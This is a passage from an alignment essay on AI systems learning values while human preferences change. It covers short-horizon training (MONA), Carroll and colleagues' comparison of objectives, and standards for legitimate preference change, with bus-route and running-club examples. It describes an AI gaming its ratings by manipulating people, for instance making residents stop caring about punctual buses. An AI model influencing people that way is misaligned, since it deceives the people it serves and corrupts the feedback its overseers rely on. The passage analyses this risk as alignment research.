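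A shorter planning horizon helps in Bob's case. An AI that considered only the next step would expect a loss of 100 and leave him alone. MONA's short-sighted training similarly removes the reward for a slanted survey. But Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people. They compare eight definitions of what the AI should aim for when preferences change. Each one either leads to influence that seems objectionable or makes the AI so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations.

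This is a problem for Christiano's hope that a narrow value learner could keep asking people questions as circumstances change. The system could learn to ask in ways that made people easier to satisfy. For example, the council's AI might find that residents who stop caring about punctual buses give higher ratings than residents whose buses arrive on time.

### What a standard for change has to include

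The numbers in Bob's example could also describe something good. Suppose an AI persuades a man to join a running club. He hates the first session and scores it −100, then comes to love running and scores every later session +100. The totals are the same as Bob's, but most people would be glad that the AI had persuaded him. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable even when the mathematics stays the same.

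The AI therefore can't tell from people's preferences before and after a change whether the change was an improvement. Requiring approval both before and after would protect Bob, but it would also keep the runner at home if he refused at the start. To treat the two cases differently, the AI needs to know something about how the change happened or how it affected the person's life.

Kanwal and Tran suggest standards of this kind. They want changes in people's preferences to be coherent and based on good evidence. People should endorse the changes on reflection and gain more control over their lives from them. There should also be limits on manipulation. Bob's change fails because it rests on false beliefs, while the runner has learned what running is like and can stop whenever he chooses.

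None of these standards describes where a person's values should finally settle. We can judge a trial unfair because the jury heard only the prosecution, without knowing what a fair jury would have decided. Similarly, we don't need a theory of perfect reflection to see that hearing both the doctors and the drivers is better than hearing only one group. Sen's point about mountains applies to ways of reflecting as well as to outcomes.

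The standards do include a modest idealised judge, because someone has to decide what people would endorse on reflection. They also leave hard cases open. Carlsmith considers a test under which we would distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as a speaker who can talk people into anything. This identifies some manipulation, but it also casts doubt on people's love for their home town, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. The egoist novel might pass, because it persuades people by what it says.

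A fair process can also produce a terrible outcome. If residents heard every side and then voted to drive a minority out of town, most people would condemn the result without looking for a flaw in the process. Judging changes therefore seems to require some firm views about outcomes, as well as standards for how people form their views. The views about outcomes can be comparisons too, since expelling the minority is worse than letting them stay, whatever the best possible town would be like.

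The council could build part of this into its citizens' panel. It could divide the members at random into two groups, give both the same evidence, and have the doctors speak first to one and the drivers first to the other. If large majorities in both groups opposed the bus route past the school, the AI could give this considerable weight. If the groups reached opposite verdicts on the car-free centre, and did so again with new members, the AI should report that the result depended on the order of the speakers. The council might then bring both groups together to hear why they disagreed, but it shouldn't assume that one of them had found the residents' real view.
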